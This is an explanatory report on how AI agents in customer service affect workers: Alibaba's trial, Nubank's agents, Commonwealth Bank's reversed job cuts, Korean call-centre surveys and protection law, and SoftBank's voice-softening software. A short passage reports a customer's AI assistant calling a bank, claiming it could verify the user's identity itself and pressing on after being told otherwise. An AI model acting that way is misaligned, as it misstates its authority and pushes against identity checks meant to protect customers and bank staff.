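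The risk of exhaustion depends on how narrowly a company defines the specialist's job. The trial had about 57 emotional escalations a day. One or two people could have handled them all at the workers' usual pace, but they would have spent every shift with customers who were already upset. If specialists had taken every escalated chat, only about one in eight would have come with an alert for frustration. Most of the others would have been technical, and many would have ended with a grateful customer. A company could also have workers take turns as specialists, which would protect their skills too.

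Mixed roles leave each worker with very few unpleasant chats, and Alibaba's workers gave better service in their other chats. But a worker who is halfway through another customer's refund may not look at the AI agent's chat until the monitoring program sends an alert, by which time the customer in that chat is angry. A better monitoring program would help mixed teams most, because they depend on it more.

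The researchers say that neither arrangement is better in every respect. They are judging from how the mixed roles worked, because Alibaba did not try specialists. The choice may change as the agent takes on more work. When the agent handles 6 per cent of chats, a mixed worker can treat supervising it as a side task. If it handled half of them, she would be responsible for far more conversations than she could follow.

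The researchers also did not measure workers' wellbeing or ask whether they were faking sympathy or wanted to leave. Workers may have been relieved to get fewer routine payment questions, or they may have missed them as an easy break between harder chats. Being responsible for a conversation that software has spoiled could be stressful even if it happens only a few times a month. Daily questions like those at the meal-delivery company would have helped to show how workers were affected. Researchers can no longer compare the two groups over a longer period, because Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended.

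### Stronger AI agents since 2024

Alibaba developed its agent in May 2024, and newer agents handle customers considerably better. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. The bank tested the agents on real customers and measured satisfaction by asking people how likely they were to recommend the service, right after the contact.

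The agent for customers whose bank card had not arrived could check the delivery and send a new card. It also looked for signs of frustration and passed frustrated customers to a person early. Satisfaction was 37 points higher than with the bank's older agent, which could only look up information or transfer the customer. The share of customers who did not need a person rose by 29 percentage points. A version built on OpenAI's GPT-5 did better than one built on the earlier GPT-4.1.

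Four of Nubank's five AI agents came within about ten points of the bank's expert workers, and the one for managing cards was 1.1 points behind. The fifth, which helped people with overdue loans, was 23.6 points behind. Customers in debt may be ashamed or frightened, but the agent also had to compare repayment plans, so emotion may not explain the whole gap. Cases were also not randomly assigned to agents and workers. If workers got the cases that the agents could not settle, the comparison favored the agents.

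Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a company can raise satisfaction by sending frustrated customers straight to people, but that doing so means automating less. Nubank scores its AI agents and its workers separately, so handing over the unhappiest customers could improve the agents' scores and lower the workers'. A manager who compared the scores without allowing for this would think the workers were getting worse. The researchers added the early handovers along with many other changes and do not say what happened to those customers, so the results do not show whether Nubank's workers handle them any better than Alibaba's did.

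Simulated complaints give a better idea of how the agents themselves deal with upset people. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 scenarios based on real complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery or taxi services. A language model played the customer and revealed details gradually in response to the agent. On average, about 22 per cent of these customers abandoned conversations with the older GPT-4o, compared with fewer than 4 per cent with GPT-5. Simulated customers may be more patient than real ones, but the improvement is large.

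GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, did best, with overall scores of about 3.6 out of 5. Both were better at choosing a suitable remedy (GPT-5 averaged 3.9) than at treating the customer well in the process (GPT-5 averaged 3.3). GPT-5 was also the main judge, although the researchers compared the scores it gave with those given by other models and by people.

The agents often offered compensation before they understood the complaint. The agent in Alibaba's refund chat similarly settled on an answer before finding out what was wrong. Models did much better when Ng and colleagues gave them all the customer's information at the start, so their main weakness was in asking for it. In a smaller test, instructions on how to handle a complaint raised GPT-5's score for its treatment of the customer from 3.17 to 3.86 but hardly changed how much compensation it offered.

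## Job cuts withdrawn at Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, decided it no longer needed 45 customer service workers, on the grounds that an AI voice bot was reducing calls. It withdrew the cuts and apologised within a month. Calls had been rising, and even by the bank's own figure the bot was probably saving the work of far fewer than 45 people. The bank moved to cut jobs only weeks after the bot went live, so it had to predict how much work would be left, whereas Alibaba's workers stayed on to supervise its AI agent.

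### From the voice bot to the apology

The bot began answering the bank's enquiries line in June 2025. It found out what callers wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. The bank said that automating simple queries would let its staff concentrate on complex ones "that need empathy and experience".

On 29 July the bank confirmed that it was cutting 45 jobs (Reuters, 2025). The Finance Sector Union, which represents the bank's workers, counted 90 cuts in all. In a notice to members, *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs*, the union blamed the voice bot for 45 of them and said that the 90 also included messaging jobs of a kind the bank had in India. Some of the cuts may therefore have had more to do with moving work abroad than with AI.

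The bank justified the 45 cuts by saying that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro. But union members report in the Finance Sector Union's *WIN* that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union called the bank's claim "an outright lie". When the bank would not disclose its call volumes, the union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

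The bank withdrew the job cuts on 21 August. In *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, Crozier (2025) describes this as following a three-week review. The 45 workers could keep their jobs, move to another part of the bank or leave with a payment. The bank told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". It called this an "error", said the roles were not redundant, and apologised to the workers.

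That statement did not mention call volumes, overtime or the voice bot, but Lee's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* cites an Australian Financial Review report that the bank had conceded calls were up. The union says managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would continue for several months. The union had an interest in presenting events this way, but its account is consistent with the newspaper's and explains the mistake better than the bank's statement does.

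The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. Suppose customers made 7,000 more calls a week than before, and the bot handled 2,000 of them. Workers would answer 2,000 fewer calls than they would have without the bot, but still 5,000 more than they used to. A bank has to base its staffing on the number of calls workers will actually receive.

The public argument was about the number of calls, with little discussion of whether callers got what they needed. Nobody surveyed the 45 workers. The union says they spent weeks worrying about how to pay their bills, and that some had been with the bank for decades.

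### Since the reversal

The bank kept another 11 roles it had planned to cut, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Another 11 CBA roles saved, redundancy dispute continues*. In October 2025 it agreed to review how it consults staff, but also announced 108 more job cuts, mostly in retail banking. The union's *CBA acknowledges they got it wrong, then announces 108 job cuts* reports that the bank said neither AI nor offshoring was the reason for these cuts.

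The union counted more than 1,000 further job cuts in 2026 by September, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026), while the bank said that over 500 of those affected had moved to other roles. Several of the largest rounds mainly affected technology staff. In another round of about 120 job cuts, automation directly affected only six positions (Henderson, 2026). These cuts give little sign that AI has since replaced large numbers of the bank's customer service workers, although a company can cut a job partly because of AI without saying so.

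Meanwhile the bank has automated more of its customer service. Tarre (2026) reported in *CommBank rolls out Microsoft-built customer service AI* that by July a new system was handling more than two million voice and messaging conversations a month. Microsoft, which built the system with the bank, reports that in May customers resolved about 84.6 per cent of self-service messaging conversations without leaving the messaging channel. This figure comes from the supplier and does not show how many of those customers phoned later.

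The system passes sensitive conversations to a worker, along with a summary and suggested replies. Rachel Round, who runs Commonwealth Bank's self-service channels, says the bank expects a person to be involved when a customer's language suggests vulnerability. The bank also says it tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them another way to get help.

### How much work 2,000 calls make

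A rough calculation suggests that 2,000 calls a week could not have justified 45 redundancies. If each call takes six minutes, including the notes, the calls take 200 hours a week. A full-time worker who spends 70 per cent of a 38-hour week on calls covers 26.6 of those hours, so the calls would occupy seven or eight people. They would have had to average 36 minutes each to occupy 45.

Another estimate uses the bot's share of calls instead of their length. Microsoft puts the bank's phone traffic at 50,000 calls a day, which is 350,000 a week if every day is the same. The bot's 2,000 calls are about 0.6 per cent of that. Information Age puts the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400, and the same percentage of them is about 14 people. This estimate is also rough, because some of those staff answer messages and the figures come from different dates.

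The bank could have made a better argument by saying that a bot that finds out what callers want may also shorten the calls it passes on, because workers no longer have to ask and fewer callers reach the wrong department. If it saved ten seconds on each of 350,000 calls, it would free about 970 hours a week. With the other 200 hours, that would be the work of 44 people. But if callers were annoyed by the bot and spent ten seconds complaining about it, the time saved on those calls would be lost.

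The saving of 2,000 calls was just as fragile, since a 0.6 per cent rise in the bank's calls would cancel it. Call volumes at most contact centres probably vary by more than that from week to week. The bank would have needed months of call data to tell whether the bot had made a lasting difference, but it announced the cuts after less than two months.

### The calls that remain

AI can take a large share of calls but a smaller share of the work. In another invented example, a contact centre gets 10,000 calls a week. Of these, 7,000 are easy, such as questions about a balance or a lost password, and take four minutes each. The other 3,000 are hard, such as disputed payments, and take 12 minutes each. All 10,000 calls take 1,067 hours, which is the work of 40 people on the same assumptions as before.

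AI then resolves 6,000 of the easy calls. The number of calls falls by 60 per cent, but the hours of work fall by only 37.5 per cent because all the long calls remain. The centre needs 25 workers. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of calls would keep only 16, and they would be overwhelmed.

The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions.

| What the AI settles | Calls left | Hours of work left | Share of remaining calls that are hard | Hard calls per hour on the phone |
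|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1,067 | 30% | 2.8 |
| 6,000 easy calls | 4,000 | 667 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 6,000 easy calls, but 600 of the customers ring back with a hard one | 4,600 | 787 | 78% | 4.6 |
| 6,000 easy calls, and hard calls now take 15 minutes | 4,000 | 817 | 75% | 3.7 |
| 6,000 easy calls and 1,500 hard ones | 2,500 | 367 | 60% | 4.1 |
| 60% of each kind | 4,000 | 427 | 30% | 2.8 |

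The share of phone time that workers spend on hard calls rises from 56 per cent before the AI to 90 per cent after it if those calls still take 12 minutes, and to 92 per cent if they take 15. The number of hard calls per hour can be misleading, because it is lower in the 15-minute case only because each call lasts longer. Chats with frustrated customers got longer in the Alibaba trial, and hard calls may well do the same if customers have already argued with a machine.

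In the basic example, customers make 3,000 hard calls a week both before and after the AI arrives. Each worker's share rises from about 75 to 120 only because the number of workers falls from 40 to 25. If the centre kept all 40, each would still take about 75 hard calls and have ten hours a week free for training, follow-up work or rest. The employer therefore largely decides whether automating easy calls makes the job more draining.

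If AI settles an equal share of easy and hard calls, the mix of calls left for workers does not change. An equal split is becoming more realistic, since most of Nubank's AI agents satisfied customers nearly as well as its expert workers did. *Why Australians should be 'concerned' by AI taking over jobs* (Daffey, 2026) reports a forecast by Mateusz Staniszewski of ElevenLabs, which sells AI voices, that AI could soon handle most enquiries and put around 90 per cent of call-centre workers out of a job. In the example, settling every easy call would remove only 44 per cent of the work. To remove 90 per cent, AI would also have to settle 82 per cent of the hard calls.

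However, a company may keep some calls for people even when AI could deal with them. Suppose that 500 of the 3,000 hard calls come from customers in distress and the company, like Commonwealth Bank, wants a person to handle those. If AI settles everything else, the remaining calls need about four workers. Each worker used to get a distressed caller about once every two hours on the phone, but would now get five an hour and no other calls. Few workers would have this job, but it would be far harder than the old one unless the company gave them much more time between calls.

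### How common the cuts are

Layoffs seem to be less common than gradual reductions. Gartner (2025), a consultancy that advises companies on customer service, surveyed 321 heads of customer service in October 2025. It found that 20 per cent had reduced their staff because of AI, while 55 per cent had kept staffing stable and were handling more customers. Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations planning major AI-related cuts would abandon those plans. Commonwealth Bank had already withdrawn its job cuts, and Klarna had resumed hiring people.

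In April, Gartner (2026) published more results from a survey of leaders in September and October 2025. Of those surveyed, 31 per cent had made layoffs because of AI or planned to make them by March 2027, 63 per cent were gradually shrinking their front-line staff by not replacing people who left, and 85 per cent were giving workers new tasks. The survey had the same number of respondents as the earlier one and is almost certainly the same survey, so these figures do not show that cuts became more common over the winter.

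The 63 per cent and 20 per cent figures are hard to reconcile. Some leaders may have counted future reductions, or not blamed AI for a vacancy they left unfilled. The results are also more than a year old and rely on managers' descriptions of their own decisions.

A company that shrinks by not replacing workers who leave avoids the kind of dispute Commonwealth Bank had. No worker receives a redundancy notice, so no one has an obvious reason to go to a tribunal, and the company can start hiring again if calls rise. Contact centres can shrink quickly this way because so many of their staff leave. If 30 per cent go each year and the company replaces only half, it will have 15 per cent fewer workers after a year without dismissing anyone. Much of the harm falls on people who would have applied for those jobs, and they are unlikely to know that the jobs existed.

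### Young workers in the payroll data

American payroll records show a similar pattern across many occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at companies that use the payroll firm ADP. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with, then compared employment in higher- and lower-ranked occupations from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026.

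The researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations ended with 89 and the others with 110, so the researchers say young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19 per cent below where it would have been had it kept pace. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

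The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because young workers in exposed jobs lost or left them more often than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they use it to improve their own work. An AI agent that answers customers should therefore threaten entry-level jobs more than an assistant that suggests replies, although an assistant can also reduce hiring if each worker handles more customers.

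The researchers also track customer service separately, as one of several case studies. The 19 per cent covers all the exposed occupations, including software development, so it is not an estimate for contact centres. Their results for occupations with few college graduates may be more relevant, because many contact-centre jobs do not require a degree. In these occupations, the most exposed jobs declined while the least exposed grew. The difference extended to workers as old as 30, so experience may protect people less in this kind of work.

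It is not clear how much of the gap AI caused. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but by only 9 points after the researchers allowed for how many workers in each occupation had degrees. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT. From 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the government's national survey, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early warning signs and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

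### Pay when the easy tasks go

Workers who keep their jobs could be paid more. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. If automation removes the tasks that need the least expertise, employers may need fewer people, but the remaining job requires more expertise and may pay more. If it removes the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, and pay may fall.

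Almost anyone can learn to read out a bank balance in a day, but far fewer people can work out why a payment went to the wrong account and explain to the customer what the bank can do about it. If software handles the balance enquiries, the bank has to hire people who can deal with the payment problems, and it may have to pay them more. But if an AI assistant investigates the payment and drafts the explanation, the bank can hire someone with less experience. Commonwealth Bank's new system answers simple questions itself and gives workers information and possible replies for the conversations it passes on, so it could raise or lower pay overall.

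A call can also be hard because the customer is upset, even if the problem is simple. The theory predicts higher pay only if few people can do the work, and employers may assume that anyone can put up with being shouted at. Glomb and colleagues found lower pay for work like this, which is emotionally but not intellectually demanding. Workers left with mostly angry callers may have a strong case for more money, but they probably have little power to get it unless the company struggles to replace them.

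So far, base pay in the payroll data differs little between more and less exposed jobs. The two effects that Autor and Thompson describe may be cancelling each other out, or employers may be slow to change wages. Base pay also excludes bonuses, which can matter a good deal in a contact centre.

### Where beginners would learn

Easy calls let new workers learn the company's systems and get used to talking to strangers with little risk of a serious mistake. In the 10,000-call example, a worker took about 175 easy calls a week before the AI arrived and about 40 afterwards.

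Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from a manual more readily than knowledge they gain through practice. They classify resolving conflicts as knowledge gained partly through practice. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on practice, while young people's employment grew more slowly in those that rely on formal learning. This is only a correlation, but it points to a problem for contact centres, which may soon want mainly people who already know how to calm an angry customer and hire fewer of the beginners who could learn to do it.

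AI could help train them, as the assistant at the software company did, but new workers there still had ordinary chats to practise on. A language model can also play an angry customer, as one did in the tests of Care-Pilot. A beginner can make mistakes with a simulated customer without hurting anyone, although she knows nobody is really upset.

The contact centre could also send all the remaining easy calls to beginners. In the example, 1,000 easy calls take 67 hours a week, enough for two or three full-time workers. If 30 per cent of the 25 workers leave each year, the centre needs seven or eight recruits a year, and each could spend about four months on easy calls. The other workers would get only hard calls. Some would probably miss getting a quick question about a balance after 12 minutes with a furious customer.

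To avoid this, the company could have people answer another 1,000 easy calls that the AI could have settled. That would take two or three more workers and raise the wage bill by about a tenth. A company that expects to need experienced staff in five years may think this is worth paying for. But those workers could leave for a competitor once trained, so each company has a reason to let others do the training.

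## Callers' anger and the protection of workers in South Korea

South Korean banks, card companies and insurers began using chatbots and voice recognition to handle routine enquiries around 2023. Workers say callers who get past these systems are often already angry when they reach a person, and most respondents to a union survey said their working conditions had worsened. South Korea has an unusually detailed law protecting workers from abusive customers. The law helps once a caller becomes abusive, but does little about the systems that made the caller angry.

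KB Kookmin Bank had a similar reversal two years before Commonwealth Bank's. In late 2023 it cut the number of companies running its call centres from six to four, citing the growth of its AI service, and about 240 workers received dismissal notices. They kept their jobs after unions and politicians protested. Kim Hyun-ju, who worked for the bank for two decades, says in The Korea Times' *What AI overtaking jobs looks like* (March 2026) that company officials have since thanked her for helping to stop such layoffs, because they might otherwise have been short of staff. She leads a union's call-centre branch, so she has an interest in telling the story this way.

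### Angry before the call begins

One card company worker told the newspaper that about a quarter of her calls now start with a complaint about the AI, though this is her impression because the company has not shared its numbers with her. One caller demanded to know whether she was human, then accused her of collecting "easy money" while machines did the work.

Some of the anger comes from small failures in the AI or in the handover to a worker. Nam Mi-kyung, who works for the National Tax Service, can see what taxpayers have already told the AI, but often cannot make sense of it. She then has to ask why they are calling, and having to explain everything again makes them angrier. Another worker described an AI that required callers to use the polite Korean forms of "yes" and "no". One customer complained to her about having to use honorifics to a machine.

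Customers have also found ways around the AI. Calls about lost cards go through quickly, so people choose that option and then ask to cancel a payment. A bank worker has noticed a sharp rise in reports of lost cards. If many people do this, customers who really have lost a card will wait longer, and the bank will have misleading records of why people call.

The AI can also create calls. Kim Hyun-ju says her bank's system sent customers messages about minor matters, such as dormant accounts, on Mondays, when the lines were already busiest. BizHankook's *Rising Complaints, Falling Jobs* describes an insurer whose voice bot rings customers about three times to check the details of an accident. Customers who miss these calls often ring back and reach a worker, who has to explain why the bot called.

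Some angry customers give up before they reach a worker. Yoon Ji-hyun, a 26-year-old teacher, gave up on a card company's AI because she thought she would snap at any person who answered. She took out a small emergency loan at a higher interest rate instead. No worker had to put up with her anger, but the failure cost her money and would not appear in a count of complaints.

Lee Young-sun, who works for Hana Bank, says she used to take about 200 calls a day and now takes 120 to 130, which last two or three times as long on average. The average length could have doubled. If 125 calls now fill an eight-hour day, each takes 3.8 minutes, and 200 calls of half that length would have filled 80 per cent of the day. If the average had tripled, her earlier calls would have filled only about half the day, which seems unlikely for someone taking 200 of them. She also handles loans now, which may take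 longer to explain, and the average rises when software takes the short calls, even if no individual call gets longer. She worries that managers will see only that each worker takes fewer calls, and cut staff.

While callers have become angrier, some employers have started using AI to score how workers speak. Kim Hyun-ju says the software checks how often workers use phrases such as "That must have been inconvenient", whether they mix two levels of politeness at a ratio of about six to four, and whether their voices stay near the musical note *sol*. The software once deducted points because it mistook the number 18 for a swear word.

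### What the surveys measured

The research institute of the Federation of Korean Trade Unions surveyed 168 call-centre workers between 2 September and 21 November 2025. Jae Lee (2026), in *S. Korea: Study finds AI introduction has worsened conditions*, reports that 63.1 per cent had received complaints related to their workplace's AI systems. Average complaints rose from 8.55 a day before AI to 10.08 afterwards, an 18 per cent increase. Since workers also reported taking fewer calls, the share of calls that were complaints must have risen by more than that. Work outside calls also increased, and the article's headline quotes a complaint about spending an extra hour after shifts on "post-call processing".

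The survey's best-known finding is that 60.8 per cent said conditions had become worse. Jae Lee links this to AI, but The Korea Times' *When AI fails, women in Korea are left to pick up the pieces* (2026) says the workers blamed "digital technologies, including AI", which could also include new monitoring software or a hard-to-use customer database.

Of the 168 respondents, probably 130 worked at centres with AI and 38 at centres without it. The reported 60.8 per cent matches 79 out of 130, but no whole number out of 168 gives that figure. The 63.1 per cent also fits a total of 130, as does the 1.5 per cent who said their employer had consulted workers about the AI. Jae Lee also reports that 23.7 per cent had expected AI to improve conditions, which matches 9 out of 38. If that figure is a share of the workers without AI, the survey does not show that anyone's hopes had been disappointed,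 although the article gives that impression.

The before-and-after comparison is weak evidence of AI's effect. Respondents had to remember how many complaints they took before AI was introduced, in some cases about two years earlier, and few people could do that to within one or two a day. Workers may also blame AI for anger caused by long queues or a change in government policy. If the federation recruited respondents through its member unions, people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Complaint records from centres with and without AI would be much more useful, and the companies probably have them.

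Abuse was also common before the current AI systems. In March 2020, 72.1 per cent of workers in sales, business and call centres said they had experienced abuse, threats or similar treatment at work in the past month, according to Baek and Lee's *Implementation of a workplace protection system and its correlation with experiences of workplace violence* (2023). Daum's *Nearly 80% of call centers workers suffer from verbal abuse, union survey reveals* (2024) reports that nearly 80 per cent of 790 call-centre workers surveyed by the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions suffered verbal abuse. The surveys used different questions, so these figures do not show that abuse increased.

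Customers seem to dislike the systems. In September 2025, the institute that surveyed the workers also surveyed 706 adults who had used AI at call centres. It found that 18 per cent were satisfied and 54.2 per cent were dissatisfied. A smaller share, 40.8 per cent, said the AI had not helped to solve their problem, so some people were probably dissatisfied with a system that had helped them or made no difference.

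*AI가 고객센터 상담원 일자리 뺏을 줄 알았는데* (백, 2026), a ZDNet Korea article, reports a commercial survey by Remember & Company of customer service staff and managers. Among respondents at companies using AI, 50 per cent named requests for a human as a main customer reaction, and 45 per cent named customers coming back with the same enquiry. More of these companies had added staff (29 per cent) than had cut them (18 per cent), and 45 per cent had moved people to other tasks. The article gives no sample size.

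Among companies that were pleased with their AI, 78 per cent had decided in advance when a person should take over, compared with 32 per cent of the disappointed ones, though well-run companies may be more likely to plan such things. Respondents ranked skill with AI tools (53 per cent) above empathy and dealing with emotions (30 per cent) as something workers need. If workers are right about their callers, employers are starting to value emotional skills less while the job requires more of them.

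### Faulty tools in Austria and China

*Artificial intelligence, emotional labor, and the quest for sociological and political imagination* (Oder and Béland, 2025) draws on interviews with workers at an Austrian call centre and also concludes that flawed generative AI tools increased their emotional labour. Oder and Béland suggest that this strain leaves workers less able to see their troubles as part of AI's wider effect on jobs, or to make them a political issue.

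The first conclusion fits the Korean accounts better than the second. Korean workers complained of more emotional strain, but they had also organised against layoffs and got them withdrawn. Unions helped them, and many of the workers journalists interviewed were probably activists. Workers elsewhere may understand the problem equally well but have no organisation to act through.

Qin and colleagues interviewed thirteen workers at a Chinese power company, who described fewer emotional problems. Their software transcribed calls and filled in forms but did not talk to customers, so its mistakes took up workers' time but did not leave them with angry callers. The transcripts tended to fail when workers most needed them. One worker said that if an upset customer stayed on the line for more than half an hour, the software might record only the first 10 or 15 minutes. It also transcribed strong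 accents poorly and split up phone numbers.

The software also labelled customers' emotions, but it relied mainly on how loudly they spoke and often labelled normal speech as a bad attitude. Most of the workers ignored the labels because they could hear how a customer felt. The workers might have been more critical in private, since the interviews took place at work and the power company employed the lead author.

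The findings of both studies depended heavily on the quality of the tool, so neither is a good guide to how workers would feel about software that worked well. The Chinese workers' relief at no longer having to memorise addresses should last, but some of the errors they complained about will disappear as speech recognition improves. Better AI would also remove some of the Korean callers' reasons for anger, but it would not remove the anger of a customer who understands that the bank has refused them a loan.

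### When the caller is an AI

In November 2026, Korean financial companies began getting calls from customers' AI assistants. A bank worker identified by the pseudonym Kim Ji-hyun told The Korea Times that she got about one such call a week at first, and two or three a day within two weeks.

Calls from assistants become difficult when the bank must confirm the actual customer's identity, for example before it sets up automatic payments for a company or reopens a housing savings account. One assistant told Kim that it could verify the identity itself. After she explained at length why it could not, it said that its user was too busy to talk and asked whether the bank could ring them. She eventually put aside her waiting calls and rang the user.

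An AI caller is unlikely to shout at her, and she doesn't need to calm it down. The call hardly counts as emotional labour by Hochschild's definition, because there is nobody on the line in whom she could produce a feeling. But she still has to be courteous, and the assistant can keep asking long after a person would have got tired or embarrassed. She hesitated before ending one call with her usual "Have a nice day" because she was unsure whom she was wishing it to.

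Two or three calls a day from assistants would be only about 2 per cent of the calls of a worker who takes 120. But each one can lead to a second call, and the number could grow quickly if people find the assistants convenient. Banks could let customers authorise an assistant in advance for simple requests. For everything else, they could give workers a fixed answer and allow them to hang up after giving it, so that each worker doesn't have to argue the point again.

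Kim still complains mainly about customers. She estimates that they express irritation about three times as often as they did before the bank automated routine enquiries. They are also reluctant to end a call because they fear they will not reach a person again. This could make calls longer even when the worker solves the problem at once.

### The 2018 law on abusive customers

Public concern about emotional labour grew in South Korea after December 2014, when a Korean Air vice-president abused a flight attendant over how the airline had served some nuts. Seoul adopted rules for its own call-centre workers in 2016, according to the Korea Economic Institute. In October 2018 a change to the Occupational Safety and Health Act required employers nationwide to protect customer service workers. The provision is now Article 41, whose title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Occupational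 Safety and Health Act* refers to "abusive language of customers".

Employers must ask customers not to be abusive, usually with a sign or a recorded message, and train workers to respond to abuse. After an incident, they must take measures such as letting the worker stop work, extending her breaks, or helping her get treatment and counselling. They must not punish a worker who asks for this protection. In October 2021 the government extended these duties to all workers, such as security guards, who face abuse from customers or other outsiders. Violations can bring fines of up to 10 million won (several thousand US dollars), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Relatives of CEOs Also Face a 10 Million KRW Fine if Found Guilty*.

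The 120 Dasan Call Center, which answers questions for the city of Seoul, has a manual on how to end a call. If the caller ignores a first warning, the worker says that the abuse makes a normal conversation impossible, that she will hang up and that the centre may restrict future calls. She also warns that threats and sexual harassment may be crimes, as The Asia Business Daily's *Sexual Harassment with Informal Speech, Nitpicking* reports. With a fixed procedure, she does not have to decide whether she has put up with enough while someone is swearing at her.

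Enforcement seems to be poor. In 2019, a labour rights group cited by the Korea Economic Institute complained that the government investigated only when workers reported abuse, and closed 80 per cent of those cases without punishment. *Mental Health Promotion Policies on Customer Service Workers in Korea*, from the Korean social policy institute KIHASA, concludes that such laws have had "little tangible effect" at work. Jung (2024), in *S. Korea: Mental health issue recognised as workplace injury for call centre worker*, describes a woman at a Hyundai Motor call centre who became depressed after customers abused her. She had her depression recognised as a workplace injury, but the outsourcing company that employed her still took no action.

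Baek and Lee tried to find out which protections work. In March 2020 they surveyed 1,349 service workers in several kinds of job through seven organisations. About 80 per cent of them had experienced abuse or threats in the previous month.

| What the employer provided | Workers reporting abuse or threats in the past month |
|---|---|
| Regular sessions with a professional counsellor | 62.5% |
| A stress relief programme | 67.1% |
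| Permission to stop serving a customer who makes excessive demands | 72.7% |
| A health protection manual | 82.7% |
| Training in how to use the manual | 82.9% |

Counselling is unlikely to stop a customer from shouting, so its place at the top of the table suggests that the survey partly measured something else. Employers that pay for counsellors may also treat their staff better in other ways or have calmer customers. Employers with the worst customers may be the most likely to write manuals, and trained workers may be quicker to recognise abuse. The survey also counted mistreatment by bosses and colleagues. Permission to stop serving a customer is the measure that could most directly reduce abuse, but even this result is only a correlation.

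The law also has a gap on AI because it treats anger as something customers do to workers, while Korean workers say their employers' systems cause some of it. A bank can comply by playing a recorded request for politeness, then keep the caller waiting for eight minutes with a bot that doesn't understand him. Many Korean call centres also belong to subcontractors, so the company that chooses the AI often doesn't employ the people who deal with its failures. Requiring companies to consult workers before introducing such a system would be more useful than another warning to customers.

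### What protection does for workers

The harm from customers' anger can continue after work. PsyPost's *Customer mistreatment can harm your sleep quality according to new psychology research* describes a study that linked mistreatment by customers to worse sleep among 71 Korean call-centre employees. The employees answered two short surveys a day for two weeks, which provides better evidence than a single survey would.

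Kim, Murthy and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Workers From Rude Customers to Enhance Organizational Identification in Emotional Labor Environments*, studied how strongly call-centre workers at a large multinational insurer in Korea identified with the company, meaning how far they saw its successes and failures as their own. Identification was lower among workers who had been there longer, which the researchers attribute to years of hiding their feelings from rude customers. This difference was smaller among workers who believed that the company's policies protected them, and among those whose supervisors put their staff's needs first.

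In this study, the benefit of protection depended on whether workers believed it was effective. A company could have a good written policy and get no benefit if supervisors disapproved of anyone who used it. But workers who already liked their employer may have given it more credit for protecting them, and those who felt unprotected may have left. The researchers did not randomly assign the policies, so they cannot rule out either possibility.

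Identification with the company also matters more to the employer than to the worker. It may reduce turnover, but Hochschild thought that workers who identified completely with their jobs risked burning out. Exhaustion and sleep would be better measures of whether protecting workers from rude customers is good for them.

### Making an angry caller sound calm

Japan has a common word for abuse by customers, *kasuhara*, short for "customer harassment". A Tokyo ordinance has banned it since April 2025, but without penalties. A national law passed that June has required employers to take measures against it since October 2026. The law covers behaviour that goes beyond what is socially acceptable and harms the working environment, so customers can still make reasonable complaints.

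In 2024 the Japanese telecoms company SoftBank announced software to protect workers from callers' anger. It softens the pitch and inflection of an angry caller's voice before the worker hears it, for example by raising a deep, threatening voice or lowering a shrill one, but leaves the words unchanged. SoftBank trained the system on more than 10,000 recordings of actors saying about a hundred phrases in different emotional tones. If a call becomes too long or abusive, the system can also warn the caller that the company will end it. SoftBank planned to start selling the software by March 2026.

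Some research supports the idea. In Gabriel's simulated calls, rudeness immediately lowered people's mood and made them fake their emotions more. If a worker is less upset, she has less to hide, so the software could reduce surface acting without requiring her to change how she thinks. But she will still hear a caller say she is useless, only in a milder voice. In the experiments by Rafaeli, Erez and colleagues, verbal aggression made it harder to remember what a customer had asked for. Softening the voice might therefore leave much of the problem unsolved, and a calmly spoken insult could even sound more deliberate.

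A worker who cannot hear anger also loses information. She may give a cheerful, routine answer to a furious caller, which will make him angrier. SoftBank's developers recognised this danger and left a little of the anger audible. Workers also listen to the voice to judge whether an apology has worked, which is harder when the caller always sounds fairly calm. After a hard call, a worker might miss the satisfaction of hearing someone calm down.

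The software poses a more serious problem when callers are frightened than when they are angry. The Korea Times describes drivers who call an insurer because their car has stopped in the middle of a motorway. They may shout, and the worker must first calm them and, if possible, get them to move somewhere safer. Software that mistook their panic for anger could make them sound less urgent. This could easily happen, since the Chinese power company's system mistook ordinary loud speech for a bad attitude. Insurers would be wise not to use the software on their accident lines.

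For routine calls the loss may be small. When one of the Chinese workers had a faulty headset and could not hear a customer, he read the live transcript and answered normally. He knew what the customer wanted, though perhaps not how she felt. A display like the emoticons that Henkel and colleagues tested could restore some of that information by showing workers that a caller is angry without making them listen to the anger.

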